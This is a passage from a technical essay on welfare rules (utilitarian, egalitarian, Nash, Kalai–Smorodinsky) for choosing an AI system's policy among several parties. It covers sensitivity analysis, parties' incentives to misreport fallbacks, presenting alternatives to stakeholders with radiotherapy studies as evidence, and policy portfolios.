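If the program includes a safety limit, it has its own multiplier. Suppose X causes two injuries per million runs, Y causes none, and the limit is 0.5 per million. The system can then run X at most a quarter of the time, and the lowest utility is A's, at 2.5. The multiplier is 5 for each injury per million runs, so raising the limit to 0.6 would raise the lowest utility to 3. A checker can confirm the result by subtracting 5 from A's utility for each injury per million. X and Y then both score zero, so no policy within the limit can give A more than 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

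### Changing the weights

The utilitarian rule's supporting weights are its inputs, (1, 1, 1), and they don't show how strongly the policy depends on them. If C's weight rises to $w$, X still scores 18 because it gives C nothing, while Y scores $2+6w$. X remains the best policy until $w$ reaches 2.67. Above that, Y is best, and the utilities jump from (10, 8, 0) to (0, 2, 6).

The Nash policy changes gradually when C's gain gets a larger exponent.

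| C's weight or exponent | Utilitarian policy | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 8, 0) | (6.23, 5.74, 2.26) |
| 2 | (10, 8, 0) | (4.40, 4.64, 3.36) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 6) | (3.33, 4, 4) |

Hall and colleagues discuss what happens when noisy measurements push a system back and forth across such a threshold. If the welfare function is continuous, the policies on either side give almost the same aggregate welfare. This is true of the weighted sum, since X and Y both score 18 at the threshold. But A gets 10 under one policy and nothing under the other, and is unlikely to consider these almost equally good.

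*Range analysis* finds the thresholds. The current policy stays optimal as long as no other action would increase the weighted sum. The *reduced cost* of an action is how much the weighted sum would fall if the system took that action once and then returned to the policy. At equal weights, the reduced cost of Y is 10, because X scores 18 and Y scores 8. Each additional unit of weight for C lowers the reduced cost by 6, so it reaches zero when that weight rises by 10/6, from 1 to 2.67.

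SAS's *The LP Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial solver, describes the same calculation for any linear program. The user specifies a direction in which the objective changes, and the solver finds the interval over which all reduced costs keep the right sign. For a policy, this requires no new planner call, only calculating the current policy's value to C in every state and then going through the states and actions once. The interval may be shorter than the range over which the utilities stay the same, because a reduced cost can reach zero in a state that the system never visits, where changing the policy does not affect the utilities.

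Finding the thresholds beyond the first takes further solves. Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996) do this with a sequence of linear programs. Planner calls also work, even if the planner returns nothing except a policy:

1. To find every threshold for C's weight between 1 and 10, planners first make a call at 10, which returns Y.
2. They calculate where X and Y score the same, which is at 2.67, and make another call there.
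3. If no policy scores more than 18 at that weight, it is the only threshold. If the planner finds a better policy, they compare it with X and with Y in the same way.

Two additional calls are enough here, and each further threshold takes about two more. Repeating this for every party would take at least $2n$ calls if each has a threshold.

Even then, the results cover changes to only one weight at a time. Lowering A's weight alone or B's weight alone never makes Y better than X, and C's weight alone can rise to 2.67 before Y overtakes X. But if A's and B's weights fall to 0.5 and C's rises to only 1.4, Y beats X by 9.4 to 9. With two policies, the single inequality $10w_A+6w_B>6w_C$ describes all the combinations of weights that favour X. With many policies and parties, the combinations form a many-sided region that is much harder to compute and to explain.

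### Changing the disagreement point

Suppose C finds a better fallback and its disagreement utility rises from 0 to 1. The condition for the Nash policy becomes

$$5+18q-54q^2=0,$$

so $q$ falls from 0.623 to 0.514. C gains about 0.66 from an option it never uses, while A loses 1.09 and B loses 0.66. The other rules respond differently.

| Rule | C's fallback is 0 | C's fallback is 1 | Change for C |
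|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (10, 8, 0) | (10, 8, 0) | 0 |
| Egalitarian, applied to gains | (3.75, 4.25, 3.75) | (3.13, 3.88, 4.13) | +0.38 |
| Nash | (6.23, 5.74, 2.26) | (5.14, 5.08, 2.92) | +0.66 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5, 5, 3) | (4.55, 4.73, 3.27) | +0.27 |

C's Nash multiplier of 0.442 is the rate at which the sum of the logarithms falls as C's fallback improves, so it doesn't give the change in C's utility. To estimate the new utilities, the solver has to solve one more linear system, using the matrix from its last Newton step. This gives (5.13, 5.08, 2.92), very close to the exact answer. The estimate is reliable only if the change is small and the lottery still uses the same policies.

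C has the same incentive if its fallback is really worth 0 and it only claims 1. Claiming 5 would raise C's utility further, to 5.45, and leave A with 0.91. But several parties may exaggerate at once. If A claims a fallback worth 5 and C claims 4, no policy satisfies both, since A's claim requires $q\ge 0.5$ and C's requires $q\le 0.33$. The parties may then reach no agreement and get zero utility, although all of them could have gained.

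Verifying the fallbacks prevents false claims but not wasteful investment in real ones. C could sacrifice up to 0.65 units of utility to obtain a real fallback worth 1 and still be better off, even though the three parties' combined utility would fall by the amount C sacrificed plus another 1.09 from the change of policy.

C can also gain by making disagreement worse for someone else. Suppose C can threaten A with a loss of 1 if the talks fail. The Nash policy then moves to (6, 5.6, 2.4), and C gains 0.14 without carrying out the threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes how Nash analysed such threats in 1953. In his game, the players first choose what they will do if they don't agree, and then receive the bargaining solution based on those choices. Nash proved that this game determines a unique disagreement point when there are two players. If planners define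 the disagreement point by what the parties would actually do, they give the parties a reason to prepare threats.

A benchmark that no single party controls, such as the policy already in use, reduces this problem. Hall and colleagues recommend measured quantities where possible, because the parties can't misreport them. But in a changing system, designers may struggle to predict what the benchmark would have given each party.

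Fixing the fallback doesn't remove the incentive to misreport utilities either. If B pretends that Y is worth nothing to it, the Nash rule selects $q=2/3$, and B's true utility rises from 5.74 to 6. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that the Nash rule can reward misreporting even when parties share items by lottery and value each item at either 0 or 1.

### What each question costs

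Some of these questions require no new planning, while others require a solve for every change the parties want to consider.

| Question | Additional work |
|---|---|
| How does the rule trade A's utility against C's? | None |
| Is the policy optimal? | One evaluation of the policy and one check per state and action |
| How far can one party's weight change before the policy does? | One evaluation of the policy and one pass over states and actions |
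| What happens after a small change in a fallback? | One system of linear equations |
| What happens after a large change in a weight, fallback or utility? | One new solve |
| What happens under every combination of weights? | A map of the frontier |

A new computation can often reuse earlier results. When C's fallback rises to 1, planners can first find the best lottery over X and Y, the policies they already have. One planner call then checks whether any other policy would improve the result.

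If each of 20 parties has a low, medium and high estimate of its fallback, varying one party's estimate at a time takes 40 additional solves, but testing every combination would take about 3.5 billion. With a stored frontier, each combination requires only a small calculation over known policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* proves that a stored frontier is enough for any rule whose score rises whenever one party gains and nobody loses, because such a rule always selects a point on the frontier.

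## The alternatives that parties do not see, and how to show some of them

Suppose the planners tell C only that the Nash policy will give it a utility of 2.26. C can't see that the egalitarian policy would have given it 3.75 while lowering A's utility by about 2.5 and B's by about 1.5. A certificate of optimality doesn't help, because it proves only that no policy has a larger product of gains.

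Without the comparison, nobody has much reason to question the rule. The parties may have adopted it because its axioms sounded fair, and they never learn that C's utility would range from 0 to 3.75 under the four rules. C also has trouble objecting that 2.26 is too little, because A and B can reasonably ask what it would prefer, and C can't name another policy. The supporting weights show how the rule values a small gain for C, but not which larger changes are possible.

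Some concerns only come up when people compare options. Suppose X requires a power line through a wood where all three parties like to walk, and nobody thought to include the wood in a reward function. If they see only the Nash policy, which runs X 62% of the time, they may assume that the line is unavoidable. Energy planners know this problem, and *G-ORACLE* (2026) points out that a mathematically optimal energy system may be undesirable or infeasible in practice. The 2022 draft by davidad contains a partial safeguard, AI services called elicitors. Some of them would generate futures that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that they would probably strongly disapprove of, which could show them what they forgot to ask for.

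### Do people decide better when they see more?

Roijers and colleagues use the term *known weights* scenario for cases in which planners know the rule and its weights in advance. The method produces one policy, and the system runs it without anyone making a selection. Decision analysts usually work in the opposite order, presenting alternatives before they ask about preferences.

Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) argue in *MGA*, with experimental evidence, that people working with models decide better when they see a few different alternatives than when they see several similar ones. A sensitivity analysis can easily produce similar alternatives. For example, if planners raise C's fallback from 0 to 0.1, the new Nash policy changes each party's utility by at most 3%, so the parties have little to discuss.

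Radiotherapy is close to a practical test, because every treatment plan trades the dose to the tumour against the dose to healthy organs. Usually a planner settles these trade-offs, and the physician approves or rejects the result. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017), physicians explored the trade-offs themselves for 22 former patients. They moved sliders, about 9 for prostate cases and 15 for brain tumours, and saw the doses change in real time. Two weeks later they compared their own plans with the ones the patients had received, without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also judged the prostate plans.

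| Cases and judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the original plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 brain tumours, planning physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 prostate cases, planning physician | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 prostate cases, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The results are mixed. The planning physicians' preference for the original plans wasn't statistically significant, and the second physician leaned towards the new prostate plans. Those plans exposed significantly less of the rectum and bladder to high doses, but also gave a high dose to less of the target area. The new brain tumour plans tended to give higher doses to both the tumour and the brainstem. The physicians who explored the trade-offs said they understood them better. Physicians spent about as much time on prostate cases as before and 30% less on brain tumours. In one brain case, the physician compared the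 two plans and wanted an average of them, which nobody could have proposed after seeing only one. The original planners had also explored a frontier with the same type of software, so the study doesn't show what happens if nobody explores it.

Other studies compare the software with conventional planning. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), novices used the software to plan treatments for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. Two expert oncologists rated these plans blind against conventional ones, and the team concluded that the software lets novices produce high-quality plans efficiently. For stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a median active planning time of 37 minutes with the software and 91 minutes for the comparison plans.

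In all these studies, one person decides for one patient. But A, B and C want different things, and understanding the trade-offs better may just help them argue. So the evidence that seeing alternatives helps is weaker for bargaining than for individual decisions.

### Too many alternatives

Nobody can take in a large frontier. The earlier example with 20 parties required a list of at least 16,796 policies, each with 20 utilities. At ten seconds per policy, a party would need about 47 hours to look at them all.

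Even far smaller sets are already hard to choose from. *Evaluation of an automated knowledge based treatment planning system* notes that choosing an efficient plan takes considerable experience, especially when physicians have to balance several tumour targets and organs. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* says the choice is demanding for physicians who have rarely made it, and reports appreciable variation between individuals. Members of the public will probably struggle with 20 sliders if specialists struggle with 15.

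Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FairDICE, add in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that decision-makers can't tell from a frontier what any of its points means for society. A point might be the best choice under some familiar idea of fairness, or under none.

Software can search the options for the user. Users of the system in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) compare or rank a few options, and the system uses their answers to suggest better ones. Two experts tried it, and both needed about twice as many questions to reach a satisfactory option by comparing pairs as by ranking. However, a system like this finds what one person wants. Twenty parties might end up at twenty different points on the frontier and would still need a rule to choose between them.

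The parties therefore need a small number of well-chosen alternatives, and there are several inexpensive ways to find them.

### Each party's own best policy

Planners who apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule have already found the best policy for each party. They can publish what each of these policies would do to everyone else.

| Policy that is best for | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
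| A (policy X) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B (policy X) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| C (policy Y) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The table shows that A and B are allies and C is on its own. C can also use it to construct a counterproposal without a solver, such as an even lottery between the last two rows, which gives (5, 5, 3). For 20 parties, the table takes 20 planner calls and has 400 entries.

The table can mislead if a party has several best policies. Suppose another policy gives (10, 3, 0). A does equally well under this policy and X, so the planner may return either one, and the table might then overstate by 5 how much B loses when the system serves A. A second solve can avoid this by maximising the other parties' total utility while keeping A at 10.

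The table may also leave out good compromises. Suppose a policy W gives (6, 6, 4). It is better for everyone than the even lottery between X and Y, but it doesn't appear because it is nobody's favourite.

### One question, one solve

If C thinks 2.26 is too little, it can ask what would happen if it got at least 3. Planners add this minimum to the Nash program and solve it again, which gives $q=0.5$ and utilities (5, 5, 3). C gains 0.74, A loses 1.23 and B loses 0.74. The geometric mean of the utilities, which the Nash rule maximises, falls by only 2.5%. This single extra solve gives C a specific offer to put to A and B.

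C may also ask for something impossible, such as at least 4 for everyone, and the solver then returns the weights that prove it.

This method depends on the parties knowing what to ask. Planners can make that easier by answering a standard question for every party, such as how much the others would lose if that party got 10% more. In the example, if C gets 10% more, A loses 0.38 and B loses 0.23. If B gets 10% more, C loses 0.57 and A gains. With 20 parties this takes 20 solves, and each party gets a starting point for its own questions.

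Any alternative that parties can adopt immediately needs a safety proof. The proofs for X and Y cover every answer in the example, but in larger models an answer may use policies that nobody has verified. In that case, the planners can include the safety limits in the program, label the answer as provisional, and look for a proof only if the parties are seriously interested in it.

### Different policies with nearly the same welfare

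Energy planners find alternatives with a method called modelling to generate alternatives. *G-ORACLE* describes the usual procedure. Planners first find the cheapest energy system, then decide how much extra cost they would tolerate, for example 5%. They solve the model repeatedly within this cost limit, each time looking for a different extreme, such as the most wind power or the fewest transmission lines. People can then compare the results on criteria that the model leaves out.

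The same procedure works for policies if a welfare rule replaces cost. The table shows how much the utilities in the three-party example can change if the parties accept a small loss in the geometric mean.

| Accepted loss | Probability of running X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 6.23 | 5.74 | 2.26 |
| 1% | 0.55 to 0.70 | 5.46 to 6.95 | 5.27 to 6.17 | 1.83 to 2.73 |
| 5% | 0.45 to 0.78 | 4.46 to 7.77 | 4.68 to 6.66 | 1.34 to 3.32 |
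| 10% | 0.37 to 0.83 | 3.70 to 8.31 | 4.22 to 6.98 | 1.02 to 3.78 |

Accepting a 1% lower geometric mean can raise C's utility by 20% or lower it by 19%. Planners can rarely estimate utilities to within 1%, so it is hard to justify choosing the exact Nash policy over nearby ones. The parties could choose among these policies for other reasons, such as the wood. But policies with nearly equal welfare can still give a party very different utilities, and whoever chooses within the 5% range decides whether A gets 4.46 or 7.77.

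Finding the range of each party's utility takes two solves, one for the highest and one for the lowest, so 20 parties require 40 solves. Once planners have a few near-optimal policies, they can create more by taking lotteries over them, because under a concave objective such as the geometric mean, a lottery is never worse than the worst policy it includes. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses this property of convex models to produce many alternative fuel import systems within seconds.

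Knowing what the alternatives have in common can be just as useful. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) distinguishes *must-haves*, investments that appear in every near-optimal design, from *must-avoids*, which appear in none. With an accepted loss of 5%, the system in the example must run X at least 45% of the time and Y at least 22% of the time, so both are must-haves. A party that wants to abolish either one would have to argue for accepting a larger loss or for a different rule.

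Claims of this kind need a proof, because a list of alternatives can have gaps. *ORACLE* (2025) compares several existing methods on a large model of the Swiss energy system and finds that they miss significant parts of the near-optimal space, including important decisions. To test whether a single option X is a must-have, planners can minimise its use directly within the accepted loss. If the minimum is above zero, X is necessary.

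Two policies can also give every party the same utility but do different things. One version of X may run its power line through the wood and another along a motorway. If no reward function mentions the wood, the utilities can't reveal the difference. Planners can look for such a policy by solving for the occupancy measure that minimises how often the system takes the actions the current policy relies on, again within the accepted loss. Each alternative takes one solve, and the parties have to look at what the system does as well as their utilities.

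### All four rules side by side

Computing all four policies takes $n+4$ solves if the exact programs fit in memory, which is 24 solves for 20 parties. Most of these are the planner calls for the ideal point. The parties can then see how much the outcome depends on the rule, and C learns that its 3.75 comes from a recognised principle of fairness, which makes it easier to defend than an arbitrary demand.

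*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) tested such a comparison on lending data. The system can approve each loan application, offer a smaller loan or refuse. A bank, the applicant and a regulator each value the possible outcomes differently. The comparison covers the utilitarian, egalitarian (maximin), Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, as well as strategies that serve one party alone or just follow the predicted outcome. For each strategy, the parties could see the bank's profits and losses, the share of loans granted, and how equally the strategy treats different groups of applicants. A second test used data on home visits for infants. Strategies with a single focus did well on their own measure but worse across the full set of measures.

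Vineis and colleagues made up the parties' rewards from plausible rules of thumb and left user studies for later, so the tests show what such a comparison would look like but not whether it helps. Their system also recommends the strategy with the best weighted score. The score rescales each measure by its range across the strategies compared, so adding a poor strategy can change which one wins, just as the far-fetched policy Z changed the scaled utilitarian result. Someone also has to choose the weights. Parties who disagree about the rule will probably find the unweighted comparison more useful than the recommendation.

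Showing the four results can also hurt C, the party it was supposed to help. A and B both do best under X, the utilitarian policy, so if the parties choose among the four by majority vote, X wins by two votes to one and C gets nothing. In davidad's procedure, stakeholders vote on whether to deploy a single proposal. All three would have reason to accept the Nash policy, since they all gain from it compared with no agreement, but C's protection depends on X not being on the ballot.

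The parties can avoid this by requiring unanimity to depart from the agreed rule. No other efficient policy would then win, because any change would leave at least one party worse off. C could still use the alternatives to argue for compensation or for a different rule next time. Another option is to show the parties the results without names before they choose a rule. They would see utilities of 10, 8 and 0 under one rule and 4.25, 3.75 and 3.75 under another, without knowing which are theirs. Three parties could probably guess, but this might work with hundreds.

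### Portfolios

The four rules are a small selection from a much larger family. A *portfolio* is a small set of policies that together are nearly optimal for a whole family of rules. Kim and colleagues compute portfolios for the *generalised means*

$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

These are the same rules as α-fairness, with $p=1-\alpha$, so they range from the egalitarian rule at $p=-\infty$ through the Nash rule at $p=0$ to the utilitarian rule at $p=1$. They don't include the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

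A set of policies is a portfolio with quality $\rho$ if, for every $p$, at least one of its policies reaches a fraction $\rho$ of the best possible $M_p$. In the three-party example, the best single policy, $q=0.536$, has a quality of 0.74. The policies $q=0.4$ and $q=0.85$, which give (4, 4.4, 3.6) and (8.5, 7.1, 0.9), together have a quality of 0.91. The parties can compare these two policies in a minute, even though the family contains infinitely many rules.

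The algorithm works through the values of $p$ from low to high:

1. It starts at $p=-\ln n/\ln(1/\rho)$. The best policy for this value is also good enough for every lower one. For 12 parties and $\rho=0.9$, the starting value is about −23.6.
2. It computes the best policy for the current $p$ and adds it to the portfolio.
3. It looks for a higher value $p'$ such that the policy is still good enough for everything between $p$ and $p'$. It tries $p'=1$ first and narrows the interval by halves if that fails.
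4. It continues from $p'$ with step 2, and stops when it reaches 1.

In step 3, the algorithm needs only one comparison to cover the infinitely many rules between $p$ and $p'$. For any policy, $M_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, so the best possible value never falls either. If a policy's mean at $p$ is at least $\rho$ times the best possible mean at $p'$, the policy is good enough for the whole interval.

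The same fact limits the size of the portfolio. From one policy to the next, the best possible mean rises by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, except perhaps in the last step. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, the mean can't rise by more than a factor of $\kappa$ in total, so the portfolio has at most

$$1+\frac{2\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

policies. For $\kappa=10$ and $\rho=0.9$ this is 44, and the number of parties doesn't appear in the formula. The bound requires all rewards to be positive, and C gets nothing from X. But the argument only uses the ratio between the best average utility and the best guaranteed utility. In the example these are 6 and 3.75, which gives a limit of nine policies.

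The bound on the number of solves grows with $\ln\ln n$, which only triples from ten parties to a million. However, each solve finds the best policy for one value of $p$, which is a whole welfare problem. In a large world model, a solve can take thousands of planner calls, and the number of calls depends on $n$. Kim and colleagues show that the best policy for one value of $p$ is a good starting point for nearby values, which should reduce the work.

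The algorithm was tested in three settings. In the first, an agency distributes aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. In the second, the Indian organisation ARMMAN decides which of 2,100 mothers should get a call from a health worker each week, and different reward functions favour different age, income and education groups. The third is a version of the taxi world described earlier, with four routes.

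| Setting | Policies in the portfolio | Solves | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 2 | 0.706 |
| | 2 | 9 | 0.904 |
| | 4 | 43 | 0.998 |
| Health calls | 1 | 2 | 0.924 |
| | 2 | 7 | 0.982 |
| | 7 | 69 | 1.000 |
| Taxi | 1 | 17 | 0.66 |
| | 3 | 44 | 0.97 |
| | 8 | 118 | 0.87 |
| | 10 | 144 | 0.99 |

A few policies were enough in every setting, but it mattered how they were chosen. For disaster aid, four randomly chosen policies had a quality of only 0.609, while the best policies for four random values of $p$ reached 0.888. The taxi results are less regular because the learning algorithm doesn't always find the best policy. The taxi portfolio of eight policies fell short of its intended quality of at least 0.9.

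Kim and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation, for when the number of solves is fixed. It solves for a very low $p$ and for $p=1$, then repeatedly solves at the midpoint of the interval that seems worst covered, so it needs only one solve per policy. For health calls, seven solves gave a quality of 0.990, compared with 1.000 after 69 solves with the main algorithm. For disaster aid, quality reached 0.921 after two solves and stayed there through the fifth.

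All three experiments chose from existing policies, 10,000 for disaster aid and 200 for health calls. Each solve was therefore a search through a list, which takes far less work than training a new policy, and 0.998 is a fraction of the best welfare *on the list*. If the list in the three-party example contained only X and Y, without lotteries, the best guaranteed utility would be zero, and a portfolio of X alone would count as perfect for the egalitarian rule even though C gets nothing. The disaster aid list came from six priorities, such as the lowest income or the greatest unmet need, and random combinations of them, so the experiment could have missed a much better policy of another kind.

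Even a perfect portfolio covers only a family of rules and leaves out most of the frontier. Because all generalised means treat the parties symmetrically, two policies with utilities (8, 2, 5) and (2, 8, 5) have the same mean for every $p$. A portfolio therefore needs at most one of them, but A and B would care very much which one it included. A policy can also come close to the best welfare while giving the parties utilities far from those under the best policy. In the two-policy portfolio above, the better substitute for the Nash policy is $q=0.4$, which reaches 92% of the best geometric mean but gives A a utility of 4 instead of 6.23.

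Covering rules that weight the parties differently is much harder. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, study portfolios for costs, such as how far different groups have to travel to a pharmacy. For rules between the lowest total cost and the lowest maximum cost, a portfolio needs a number of solutions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For all weighted sums, their upper bound is

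$$n\left(\frac{12\ln(4n\kappa/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is now the largest ratio between two groups' costs under the same solution and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. With $\kappa=10$ and a tolerance of 10%, this is about 1,600 for two groups and 2.2 million for three. Actual portfolios can be far smaller, but Gupta and colleagues prove that exponential growth in $n$ is unavoidable in general.

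A portfolio for one family of rules also may not suit another. For any weights, either X or Y maximizes the weighted sum of the three parties' utilities, but each leaves at least one party with nothing. This portfolio is therefore useless for the egalitarian rule unless the parties accept a lottery.

### Approximate frontiers for neural networks

If each solve requires a full training run, even the 43 solves for disaster aid may be too many. Developers can instead train a few networks and try to fill in the policies between them.

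Radiotherapy software does this for treatment plans. For $n$ objectives it computes between $n+1$ and about $4n$ plans, so 15 objectives need at most about 60. When a physician moves the slider for an objective, the software blends the stored plans. This works because radiation doses add up, so a blend of two plans delivers the same blend of their doses, apart from small changes when the software converts the result into beams the machine can produce.

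Lotteries over policies have the same property. Developers could train one network for each of 20 parties, measure each network's utility for every party, and let the parties adjust the probabilities with sliders. The software could update all 20 utilities immediately without further training. But a compromise like W might be better for everyone than any of these lotteries, which is the same weakness shown in the table of single-party policies.

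To find such compromises, developers can average the parameters of the trained networks. The averaged network is a new policy, and its behaviour isn't an average of theirs. In the earlier example with two checkpoints, even averaging the action probabilities did worse than a lottery, and averaging parameters is less predictable. Developers therefore have to test each averaged network against the lottery with the same proportions. If the network is no better, they should keep the lottery, which also needs no new safety proof once its component policies have one.

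Another approach is to train a single network that takes the parties' weights as an extra input, so that a user can set any weights and see what the system would do. If the network is trained to maximise a weighted sum, it can hide some of the available compromises. In the three-party example, even a perfectly trained network would jump from X to Y as C's weight passes 2.67, and the parties might conclude that nothing in between is possible. A network that takes $p$ or a minimum utility for each party as its input could show the intermediate policies, but it would have to learn to randomise and would be harder to train than one that maximises a weighted sum.

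Developers can combine these methods with a portfolio. They collect the single-party networks, the averaged ones and a range of settings of the adjustable network, measure every party's utility under each, and run the portfolio algorithm on the list. Most of the extra work is then simulation. As in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the quality figure would apply only to the list, so C couldn't learn from it whether further training would have produced something better.
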